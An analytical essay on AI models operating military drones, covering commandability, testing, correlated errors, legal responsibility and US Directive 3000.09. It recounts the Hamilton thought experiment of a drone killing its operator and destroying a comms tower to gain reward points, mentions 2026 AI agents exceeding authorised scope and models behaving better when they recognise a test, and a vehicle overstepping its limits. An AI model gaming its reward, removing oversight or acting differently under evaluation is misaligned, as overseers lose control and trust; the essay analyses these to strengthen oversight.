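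An owner can also give an AI access to only some of a drone's functions. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an "untrusted commander". Their server sits between the model and the aircraft, checks every command, asks for confirmation of dangerous ones and has no connection point open to the public internet. Whoever runs the server can let a model read the battery level without letting it start the motors.

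Giving an AI access to a drone used to take a lot of engineering. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems and found that 12 worked with only one AI model, and changing the model meant rewriting code or prompts. With a common interface, a unit can connect a new AI by changing a setting, perhaps without the review that new equipment would get.

Authentication also can't show that a person is in charge. A valid key proves that a command came from an authorised station, but an AI at that station would use the same key as the pilot it replaced. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine according to the manufacturers who spoke to CSIS, needs a PIN before each mission. The PIN stops an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function. It would also require a person to take part in every mission, unless someone stored the PIN in the AI's software.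 To prove that a human was operating a drone, a force would need control-room records of who was on duty, what they saw and what they did.

### Delay, unfamiliar conditions and ground crews

Delay on the link slows a human pilot as much as an AI, so the only delay that counts against the argument is the AI's own thinking time. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 58 metres in the 3.5 seconds that Gemini 3.7 Flash took over each step, and 10 metres in the small model's 0.6 seconds. A large model that steered the drone itself would have little chance of hitting that truck, but it could choose the truck and leave the dive to a faster program, as human pilots already do with terminal guidance. Even 3.5 seconds is quick for a decision about a target, since the operator in the earlier veto example took 11 seconds from the first sign of trouble.

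Unfamiliar conditions are a bigger problem. The Delft drone's vision software relies on rectangular gates, whereas people can fly through gates of other shapes without retraining. The drone also could not detect other aircraft, and it flew into one in a race between four AI drones. Language models are more flexible, but their success can still depend on details of the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke asked the same models to upload and fly a simple route on both the ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots. Five models succeeded every time on ArduPilot, but only three did on PX4, where three others failed every time. In the failures that remained after the researchers fixed a fault in their own server, the drone took off but did not fly away from its launch point.

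The claim that an AI can operate any drone that a person can operate remotely is too strong, at least for now. An AI that operates one drone well may fail with another, and nobody can be sure without testing it on that aircraft in the conditions where it will fly. People have the same problem to a lesser degree. CSIS notes that flying an FPV drone takes quite different skills from flying a camera drone that stabilises itself, so a good pilot of one may crash the other. An AI can, however, operate many of the drones that people operate remotely, in conditions close to those in which someone has tested it.

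The need for people to arm, launch and repair drones doesn't weaken the argument that an AI can operate any drone a person can operate remotely, because human pilots need this help too. K-2's pilots, for example, depend on a distant launch crew. The need for ground crews is evidence against the larger claim that an AI could run a drone campaign by itself. So is the need for planning. Routes for Ukraine's long-range drones often have more than 1,000 waypoints, and analysts and intelligence officers prepare the missions. The crews and planners could refuse to take part, which gives them some control over an AI operator as well as over a human one.

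A force may start using AI operators before the second premise comes true. A commander whose pilots hit 10 to 15 per cent of the time needs only an AI that does better than the pilots available, even if it can't fly like a champion. The commander can count hits within a day, but attacks on the wrong people are much harder to count and may take months to come to light. A force could therefore adopt an AI as an operator because it flies well, without having tested its judgement of targets.

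## Whether an AI operator is harder to command than a human one

Commanders have never been able to test every soldier's judgement before a battle or watch what each one does during it. A captain whose company attacks a village at night sees very little of the fighting. The captain gives orders, relies on training, supervises where possible and reports misconduct for punishment afterwards.

Defenders of AI operators argue that an AI fits into this system at least as well as a person does. They say that it can also accept orders and limits, that engineers can test it far more often than anyone can test a recruit, and that it doesn't panic or seek revenge. The argument combines premises from several authors, most of whom write about autonomous weapons in general, but it applies to any AI operator that decides, or helps decide, what a drone attacks.

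The argument that an AI operator is no harder to command than a human one is fairly convincing for software that does one job within fixed limits, but much weaker for a general-purpose model that has to interpret orders. It also leaves out the danger that a single flaw could affect thousands of AI operators at once, because they can all be copies of the same model. Human armies face this danger to a much smaller degree.

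### Orders that state a purpose

Western armies already teach officers to give up detailed control. In mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO, a commander sets out an operation's purpose, the result wanted and the risk worth taking, and subordinates choose the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this practice to machines. It argues that directly supervising each action wastes the advantages of autonomy, because it slows decisions and needs a link that an enemy can jam. A commander would instead state an intent and set limits, and the machine would act by itself within them.

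Mission command also requires mutual trust, and in this respect machines differ from soldiers. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have confidence in a machine but that the machine can't trust the commander in return. They think machines can satisfy the other principles they assessed, including understanding the commander's intent and using initiative within limits. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker had answered "yes and no" to whether machines could satisfy four of those principles.

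The case for this more optimistic rating rests largely on a hypothetical scenario. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry a soldier, unconscious after an attack, to a field hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

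Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a sign of competence, as it would be in a good sergeant. But the vehicle exceeded its authority because it had lost contact with the person who set the limit. An armed drone that worked the same way might leave its geofence to attack a truck if its mission was to destroy trucks.

A sergeant learns over years which limits can be relaxed in an emergency. With an AI operator, someone has to decide this before launch. The limits that must never be relaxed belong in a separate monitor that the AI can't override, and only the flexible ones belong in the order.

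### Fear, anger and reluctance to kill

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin is convinced that robots can come to behave better in battle than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can have better sensors than a person and combine more information before it fires. It also needn't force new information to fit an existing belief, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done before shooting down an Iranian airliner. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report their crimes.

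Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

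But these were troops deployed in Iraq, whereas an AI operator replaces a remote pilot. A pilot watching a road 100 kilometres away doesn't have to shoot first to stay alive either, so the robot mostly loses that advantage. Anger remains a problem, because a remote pilot may have lost friends in the war. Arkin also cites writers who think that distance makes killing easier, since the person who fires never has to face the result.

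An operator without emotions also has no reluctance to kill. According to a 1947 army study that Arkin cites, only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians dispute that figure, but many soldiers do hesitate. An army misses some targets as a result, but hesitating also gives a soldier a moment to notice that a man with a long bundle on his shoulder is carrying tools rather than a weapon.

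The claim that robots will behave better is still a prediction, and Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether his own attempt to build such a robot would succeed. His list of unsolved problems includes turning the laws of war into something a machine can apply and distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. An AI operator that feels no anger may still kill civilians if it can't recognise them.

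### Following the wording of an order and missing its intent

No order states everything the commander wants. A commander who tells an AI operator to let no vehicle through on a road until morning presumably doesn't want it to hit an ambulance, but the order as worded includes ambulances. A soldier fills such gaps from experience. Language models can fill many of them too, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. But developers also train AI systems by scoring what they do, and a system can earn a high score in ways nobody intended.

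People do this as well. Arkin's explanations for war crimes include unclear orders and pressure to produce a high count of enemy dead. An officer whose promotion depends on that count has an incentive to count farmers among the enemy dead. But the soldiers under that officer can see what is happening, and one of them may object.

The best-known example involving an AI is a story about a drone that attacked its own operator. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, an AI-enabled drone was assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, whose refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers deducted points for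 killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reports that he called the story a thought experiment from outside the military and said the Air Force had never run it. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) had no further details, including the thought experiment's source outside the military.

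An example shows why people found the story plausible. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60, and one that kills the operator and destroys every site scores 100. With a 30-point penalty for killing the operator, the second drone still scores 70, which is more than it would get by obeying. A 50-point penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower and then every site.

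The trainers could instead award 10 points each time the drone obeys a refusal. The drone would then score 100 with or without an operator, so it would gain nothing by cutting off the orders, though it would also gain nothing by protecting the operator.

The drone in the story also has a badly designed control system. The War Zone asked why a drone that needed human approval could fire without it, and why the designers had deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them, for example with a geofence. If every attack needs approval, killing the operator doesn't help the drone, because no more approvals can arrive. It helps only if the drone treats the lack of a reply as permission, in which case the operator never had more than a veto.

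Hamilton said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to realise that such an outcome was plausible. He may be right, but since nobody ran it, the story can't show that any AI has behaved this way or how often one would. It illustrates how a carelessly designed scoring system can reward an AI for getting rid of its supervisor.

Better evidence that AI systems can go beyond their orders came in 2026, when AI agents exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. This matters more for general-purpose models than for narrow guidance software. A general-purpose model can make plans, write code and use other computer systems, so it may get round a restriction in a way its developers never thought of. Terminal guidance software can hit the wrong truck, but it has no information about an operator or a tower and can only steer one aircraft.

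A force that uses a general-purpose model as an operator should therefore restrict what the model can access, as Ramos Silva and Burke do with their server.

### Whether test results carry over to battle

Engineers can give an AI operator thousands of test targets, far more than an officer could sit through before every deployment. Suppose the AI judges 3,000 independent targets without an error. A system that was wrong once in every 1,000 targets would manage this only about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. The engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. They can rerun the whole series after each software update.

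That confidence applies only to conditions like those in the test. An enemy has reason to change those conditions by repainting trucks, building decoys or moving troops in civilian vans. Weather and terrain also change. If the testers used only summer footage, 3,000 correct answers are very weak evidence of how the system will perform in snow.

Training doesn't fully prepare people for battle either. In the Surgeon General's report, 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond, despite ethics training. But soldiers who don't know what to do often realise it, and can hold fire or ask someone. To do the same, an AI operator needs a reliable way to detect that a scene differs from its tests, and a rule that it must then stop and ask.

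A capable general-purpose model might also recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in the field, as people do when an inspector visits. Testers can reduce this problem by using recordings from real missions and making unannounced checks of the model's decisions during operations.

The approval of an AI operator should therefore name the model version, terrain, season, sensors and target types that the tests covered. A commander who uses the operator outside those conditions is relying on an untested system, however good its record.

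### When every copy makes the same mistake

If a force installs the same AI model on every drone, a single flaw can affect all of them, whereas a human pilot who misjudges a target usually makes that mistake alone.

If operators carry out 1,000 attacks, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, and make their errors independently, they will hit the wrong target 10 times on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most such campaigns would have between 7 and 13 errors, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500.

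If all the copies of one model fail together, the average is still 10 errors, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. A commander who knows only that the error rate is 1 per cent can't tell whether the copies will fail separately or all at once.

In real forces, errors are partly independent and partly shared. Copies of a model see different scenes, so a blurred picture or an odd camera angle may mislead one drone and not the next. But a new paint scheme, a faulty update or an enemy trick could mislead many of them on the same day. People's errors are also partly linked, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. The two Patriot errors of 2003 came within ten days of each other, which suggests that the batteries' shared design and training contributed to both.

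Statisticians describe how far errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For n attacks with an error rate of p:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 1,000 attacks, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10, because so many pairs of attacks can go wrong together.

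The table adds two mixed cases. In the "partly shared" case, half of the expected errors occur separately. The other half come from a hidden flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing during the campaign and would spoil half of all attacks. In the last case, two models with unrelated flaws carry out 500 attacks each.

| How errors occur | Average errors | Usual result | Worst 1 in 100 campaigns |
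|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 7 to 13 | About 18 or more |
| Partly shared | 10 | About 5 | About 500 |
| All copies fail together | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Two models, each failing as a whole | 10 | 0 | 500 or more |

A force whose operators share some of their errors will usually look better than it is. In 99 campaigns out of 100, it makes about half as many errors as a force of independent operators with the same average error rate. Its commanders will probably trust it more after each of these campaigns and use it more widely, so the shared flaw will affect more attacks if it appears.

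Using two models cuts the chance of 1,000 errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, since both would have to fail. It doesn't lower the average number of errors, and the chance that at least one model fails rises to about 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two models' flaws are unrelated. Two models from different companies may have learned from the same pictures, or one company may have built its model on the other's. A force that wants a mixed fleet should test the models for shared errors before relying on them to fail separately.

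Staged release also limits the damage. If a force sends a new model on 20 attacks and checks every result before the next batch, a flaw that affects all copies causes 20 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. Smaller flaws are harder to catch, because a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, five times the accepted rate, still has about a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 attacks without an error.

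The checks also have to come quickly. If investigators need two weeks to find out whom an attack killed, a force that makes 50 attacks a day will have made 700 more by then. Checks made in September won't find a flaw that appears only in snow, so the force has to keep checking throughout the campaign and after each update.

Identical copies of an AI are easier to correct than human pilots. Once engineers have fixed a flaw, they can update every copy in a day, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one by one. But the same update system could spread a new flaw to the whole fleet overnight, which is a good reason to release updates in stages.

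### Punishment

Armies threaten soldiers with prison partly so that they will behave when no one is watching. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) argued that docking a machine's wages, locking it up, damaging it or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would matter morally as much as a soldier does. Sending it to war in a soldier's place would put an equally important life at risk, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

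Punishment deters people because they have interests that can conflict with their orders. An AI operator may have no comparable interests, and its owner can correct it by retraining it, tightening its limits or taking it out of service. The people who build, buy and deploy it still have careers and liberty to lose, so the threat of punishment can deter them.

Retraining can correct an AI's behavior, but only after somebody has noticed the harm. A soldier fears a court martial even in situations that no instructor foresaw. A penalty in training can be less effective. In Hamilton's story, the drone's penalty covered attacking the operator but not attacking the tower. People also look for loopholes, but they know that a court can convict them for what they meant to do.

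### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow is better known for a related argument about responsibility. He imagines that an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI makes no targeting error and knows that the soldiers want to surrender. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

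The programmers may have warned the buyer that such things could happen. If the system learns from experience, they also couldn't have predicted or controlled what it did. Sparrow compares them to the parents of adult children. The commander's orders influenced the machine but didn't determine its choice, so it would be unfair to punish the commander for it. The machine can't be punished, which Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because armies owe the people they kill, and their families, someone who can answer for each death.

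The argument applies only when an AI operator chooses targets in ways that neither its developers nor its commander could foresee. Sparrow accepts that officers should answer for existing weapons that go astray, as they do for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. The same reasoning covers a drone with terminal guidance whose pilot has picked the target.

Even then, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that responsibility does not disappear. Sparrow had compared such machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't bear full moral responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them kill, and Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for those deaths. Anyone who hands a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it is negligent and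 responsible for the result.

Others reach a similar conclusion from the structure of armies. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility among a weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people make the decisions that lead to deployment. Even Schieman, summarising the argument for a responsibility gap, grants that people are in an obvious sense responsible for what lethal robots do.

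But showing that people made decisions doesn't show that any of them did wrong. Simpson and Müller concede this with the example of a bridge. If engineers build it to a sensible standard and it collapses in rainfall that comes once in 300 years, the deaths may be no one's fault. A single bad reaction to a drug can't even show whether the drug meets its standard, because regulators have to compare the number of reactions with the number of patients.

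An AI operator that chooses targets is more like the drug than the bridge. Suppose a regulator allows an average of 1 wrong attack in 100. An operator that exactly meets this limit has about a 26 per cent chance of making two or more wrong attacks in its first 100, so two would be weak evidence that anyone had been careless. Sparrow could fairly reply that the families of the dead are owed more than a statistic. He accepts that wars fought by humans also cause accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that makes such deaths normal.

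The law currently places most of the burden on the commander. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a commander who receives a recommended target from an AI system. An ally supplied the model and built the intelligence picture. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander didn't build or review the system and can't fully audit it, but is still responsible for the strike.

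The Cove bases that responsibility on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. These articles require commanders to prevent breaches by those under their command, and make superiors liable if they had enough information to expect a breach but didn't take feasible steps to stop it. The drafters of 1977 had human subordinates in mind, so a court would have to decide how far these rules cover software. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill any gap in responsibility.

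If only the officer on duty faces consequences, the people who bought the model, accepted its error rate and set the ninety-second limit may face none. A force can avoid this by recording in advance who approved the test results, who set the limits and who may order attacks. The Cove suggests that after each AI-derived strike, units also record the model, its confidence score and the checks people made. Investigators would then know whom to question and could judge each person on what they knew.

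### Unlawful orders

An AI operator can be too easy to command. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but an AI may carry them out.

People sometimes refuse orders, but not reliably. When American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, some soldiers refused to fire, but many others obeyed. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. The marines who wouldn't commit to reporting a comrade were unlikely to defy an officer quickly.

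Designers can build some refusals into an AI operator. The Cove describes an Australian proposal from 2018 called "minimally-just autonomy", under which a weapon must learn to avoid protected objects and people who signal that they are surrendering. A separate monitor could fairly easily enforce a list of hospital coordinates, but recognising surrender from the air is much harder. An AI also depends on the information its superiors give it, and a commander who wants to kill villagers can label them as fighters. A human pilot who sees children on the video might not believe the label. Developers could train a model to check such labels too, but only if its owner wanted that.

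Governments may not want an AI operator that can refuse orders, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. An army can't accept an operator that unpredictably refuses lawful orders, and an enemy might learn to provoke refusals, for instance by painting hospital markings on ammunition trucks. But refusals give no protection against a commander who can switch them off.

An officer who plans a massacre with human pilots needs many people to take part, and any of them might refuse or talk. With AI operators, the officer needs only the ground crews and whoever maintains the software, and they may never learn what the drones attacked. A force could restore part of this check on officers by requiring someone outside the commander's chain to approve any change to which orders the AI refuses, as range safety staff control the termination system on a test range. It could also send the attack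 records to that person automatically, so that the officer who gave an order can't delete the evidence.

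## What United States rules on human judgement require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials outside a commander's unit to approve some weapons that choose their own targets, and specifies which ones. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the armed forces and the rest of the department, but not other American agencies or allied armies.

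The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control the weapon by hand. News reports have often described it as doing one or the other.

### Judgement without a human in the loop

The central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with care and in line with the law of war. A drone can therefore meet the design rule even if a tired operator breaches the duty of care by approving a target without looking at it.

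People can exercise this judgement before launch. For example, a commander exercises it by waiting until scouts have checked an area of trenches, then sending a drone to search four square kilometres of it for ten minutes, even though nobody approves the final target. The Congressional Research Service describes the standard as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. The directive also explains how to get autonomous weapons approved, which would be unnecessary if every attack needed a human in the loop.

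No fixed level of human judgement counts as "appropriate". A 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls the word "a flexible term" because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The directive covers the four conditions of control unevenly. On information, it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that show them the system's status. On obedience, it requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and the Pentagon's principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of drones per operator, or require a data link that lasts until impact.

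### Testing, limits and lost links

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. After a change to the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. Under the 2012 edition, all this was meant to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 edition calls for "sufficient confidence" instead, which more accurately reflects what tests can do. Neither edition gives an error rate. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

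A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone with no link to its operator can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

But losing the link doesn't by itself end the attack. If jamming cuts the link three minutes into the ten-minute search, the drone may keep searching for the remaining seven. A drone can also keep flying after its attack has ended, and the directive doesn't require anything like the independent termination receiver that American test ranges use.

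The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon with poor or no communications could attack only targets that an authorised person had selected. The 2023 edition has no such sentence and deals with lost communications less directly.

The 2023 edition still requires senior approval for a drone that is meant to look for new targets when its link fails, because such a drone has an autonomous mode. It no longer includes a specific duty to prevent the same behaviour when nobody intends it. For example, a drone might lose its link while following a truck, then lose sight of the truck and lock on to a bus. The 2012 edition specifically required designers to guard against this. Now they have only the general duty to minimise failures, although the glossary lists jamming and poor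 communications as causes of failure.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Person at the controls | "Human operator" in the main definitions | "Operator", which the glossary defines as a person |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those that defend crewed platforms and installations and don't select people as targets | Those that attack only equipment, now including ones that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
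| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles and pass tests of robustness |
| Waiver of senior review | Could not cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review, though another paragraph still requires one |

### Senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development, which starts roughly when a preliminary design is ready. Before units can use the weapon in operations, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research.

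At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, that the weapon will stay within its limits, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have shown that the controls and training work, the lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures.

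Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, nor do weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as some kinds of jamming) to equipment. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. This exemption makes sense because such weapons have to react in seconds, but Patriot batteries doing much the same job shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

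In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the rule on human judgement or the chapter on testing.

Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, to send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. But according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has also publicly disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons the reviewers have approved, or whether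 they have ever rejected one.

### One drone in four versions

Ukraine doesn't have to follow the directive, but suppose an American unit flew a small drone like the Bumblebee.

A scout drone that carries only a camera falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms, even if an AI flies it from take-off to landing. The exclusion is less certain if the AI on the scout drone picks targets and sends them straight to an armed drone, because the two would be working as one weapon.

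The directive again appears not to cover an explosive drone that a pilot steers into a truck, as K-2's pilots do. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones, and an explosive drone on an optical fibre closely resembles a wire-guided missile. A reusable drone that drops a grenade is harder to call a munition, but the grenade is an unguided munition, which the directive also excludes.

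If the pilot chooses the truck, and software then tracks it and flies the dive, the drone is semi-autonomous. The glossary lists terminal guidance among the functions such a weapon may have, provided an operator still decides which target to attack. The testing, controls and training must meet the directive's requirements, but the drone doesn't need senior review.

If software chooses the truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon. An attack on a truck doesn't fit any of the defensive exemptions, so the drone needs both senior approvals unless an earlier approval covers it or the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

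| Version | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Outside the directive | No |
| Pilot steers it into the target | Apparently outside the directive | No |
| Software tracks a target that the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software chooses the target | Autonomous | Yes, unless an earlier approval or a waiver applies |

Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely a person chooses its target. The operator of a semi-autonomous drone may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and let the software decide which tank to hit. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, doesn't count as a group, so 20 drones ordered to attack military trucks on a stretch of road are autonomous weapons. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 would be harder to classify. The drones might count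 as semi-autonomous if planners had marked particular rows of parked aircraft, but not if the warheads were meant to go off over any aircraft of the right type.

Some homing weapons lock on only after launch. The directive still counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. It doesn't specify how high that probability has to be, and a long flight can lower it a great deal. Suppose a crew picks three military trucks in a car park where, on average, one civilian vehicle an hour arrives at random and stays. The chance that the seeker will find at least one vehicle nobody selected is about 8 per cent after a five-minute flight and about 95 per cent after three hours. Even if the crew used the same weapon and procedure both times, it would be hard to maintain after three hours that an operator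 had selected everything the drone might hit.

### When an AI replaces the pilot

If the American unit replaces the pilot who steers the drone by hand with an AI at the control station, the directive probably then covers the drone, even though the aircraft and the link stay the same. The exclusion for manual guidance applies only to guidance by "the operator", whom the glossary defines as a person. The Department of Defense also defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator actively controls from elsewhere. The drone would no longer meet that definition, although an engineer would still call it remotely operated.

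The drone's new category depends on who chooses the target. If a person picks the truck and the AI only steers, the drone is semi-autonomous, because the AI is providing terminal guidance from the ground. The same is true if the AI suggests a truck and a person decides to attack it. If the AI chooses the truck and attacks, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The unit would then need senior review, which is also required for ordinary weapons modified to be autonomous.

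However, the directive never mentions an AI that commands a weapon from the ground, and it leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person has to intervene, wherever the computer is. Someone who wanted to avoid a review could therefore argue only weakly that the aircraft is the weapon system, that nobody has modified it, and that the AI merely replaces a crew member. But a unit that buys an AI model as office software and later connects it to a control station might not think of the directive.

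The 2023 edition dropped the word "human" from "human operator" in its main definitions. This makes no difference as long as the glossary defines an operator as a person. If a future edition let software count as an operator, a drone could be classed as semi-autonomous even if an AI did all the flying and targeting, because an "operator" would have selected the targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update. Adding a sentence on AI operators would be a good first change.

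Approval for one AI model also doesn't automatically cover its replacement. A drone needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. Swapping models may take only a change of setting, but the new model can behave quite differently. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a commander who wants the latest model quickly has a reason to call the change minor.

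### Autonomous modes that are switched off

Many drones could soon carry software that can choose targets but has that function disabled. Such a drone arguably fits the directive's definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and attack targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected.

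Whether a weapon needs senior review depends mostly on intention. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs review, but a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A manufacturer could leave the target-choosing code on the drone and describe it as a future feature. If the Pentagon accepted that nobody intended to use the code, units could receive thousands of these drones without the three senior officials reviewing it.

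Two rules guard against misuse. The Pentagon must document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before units can use it. Regional and other senior commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Without that approval, a captain whose drones keep losing their links can't lawfully switch on the autonomous mode to save the mission. The approval could take months, though the captain may be able to switch the mode on in seconds.

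A safer design would leave the target-choosing software off the drone until the reviewers had approved it. If that isn't practical, the software could require a digital key that someone outside the unit holds. Turning it on would then take at least two people and leave a record.

### Changes and plans in 2026

In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg later obtained the document, and NDTV carried its account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would take people from in the loop to on the loop. It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying on AI alone raises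 serious moral and legal problems. The chapter calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The practice it describes is stricter than the directive requires, so the Pentagon could abandon it without breaking the directive. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

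On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI for national security. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. Under this definition, an AI operator could carry out orders from the chain of command but couldn't be part of it.

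The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". If the Pentagon applied this throughout a flight, it would rule out drones that keep attacking after they lose contact. The requirement could also mean only that engineers correct the software between flights, so its effect depends largely on how the new directive uses the word "controllable".

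The White House is much clearer about suppliers. No company may have the power to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or to change it substantially without the government's approval. This would bar a model maker from holding a key that it could withhold to shut down an AI operator, but the Pentagon could still hold one.

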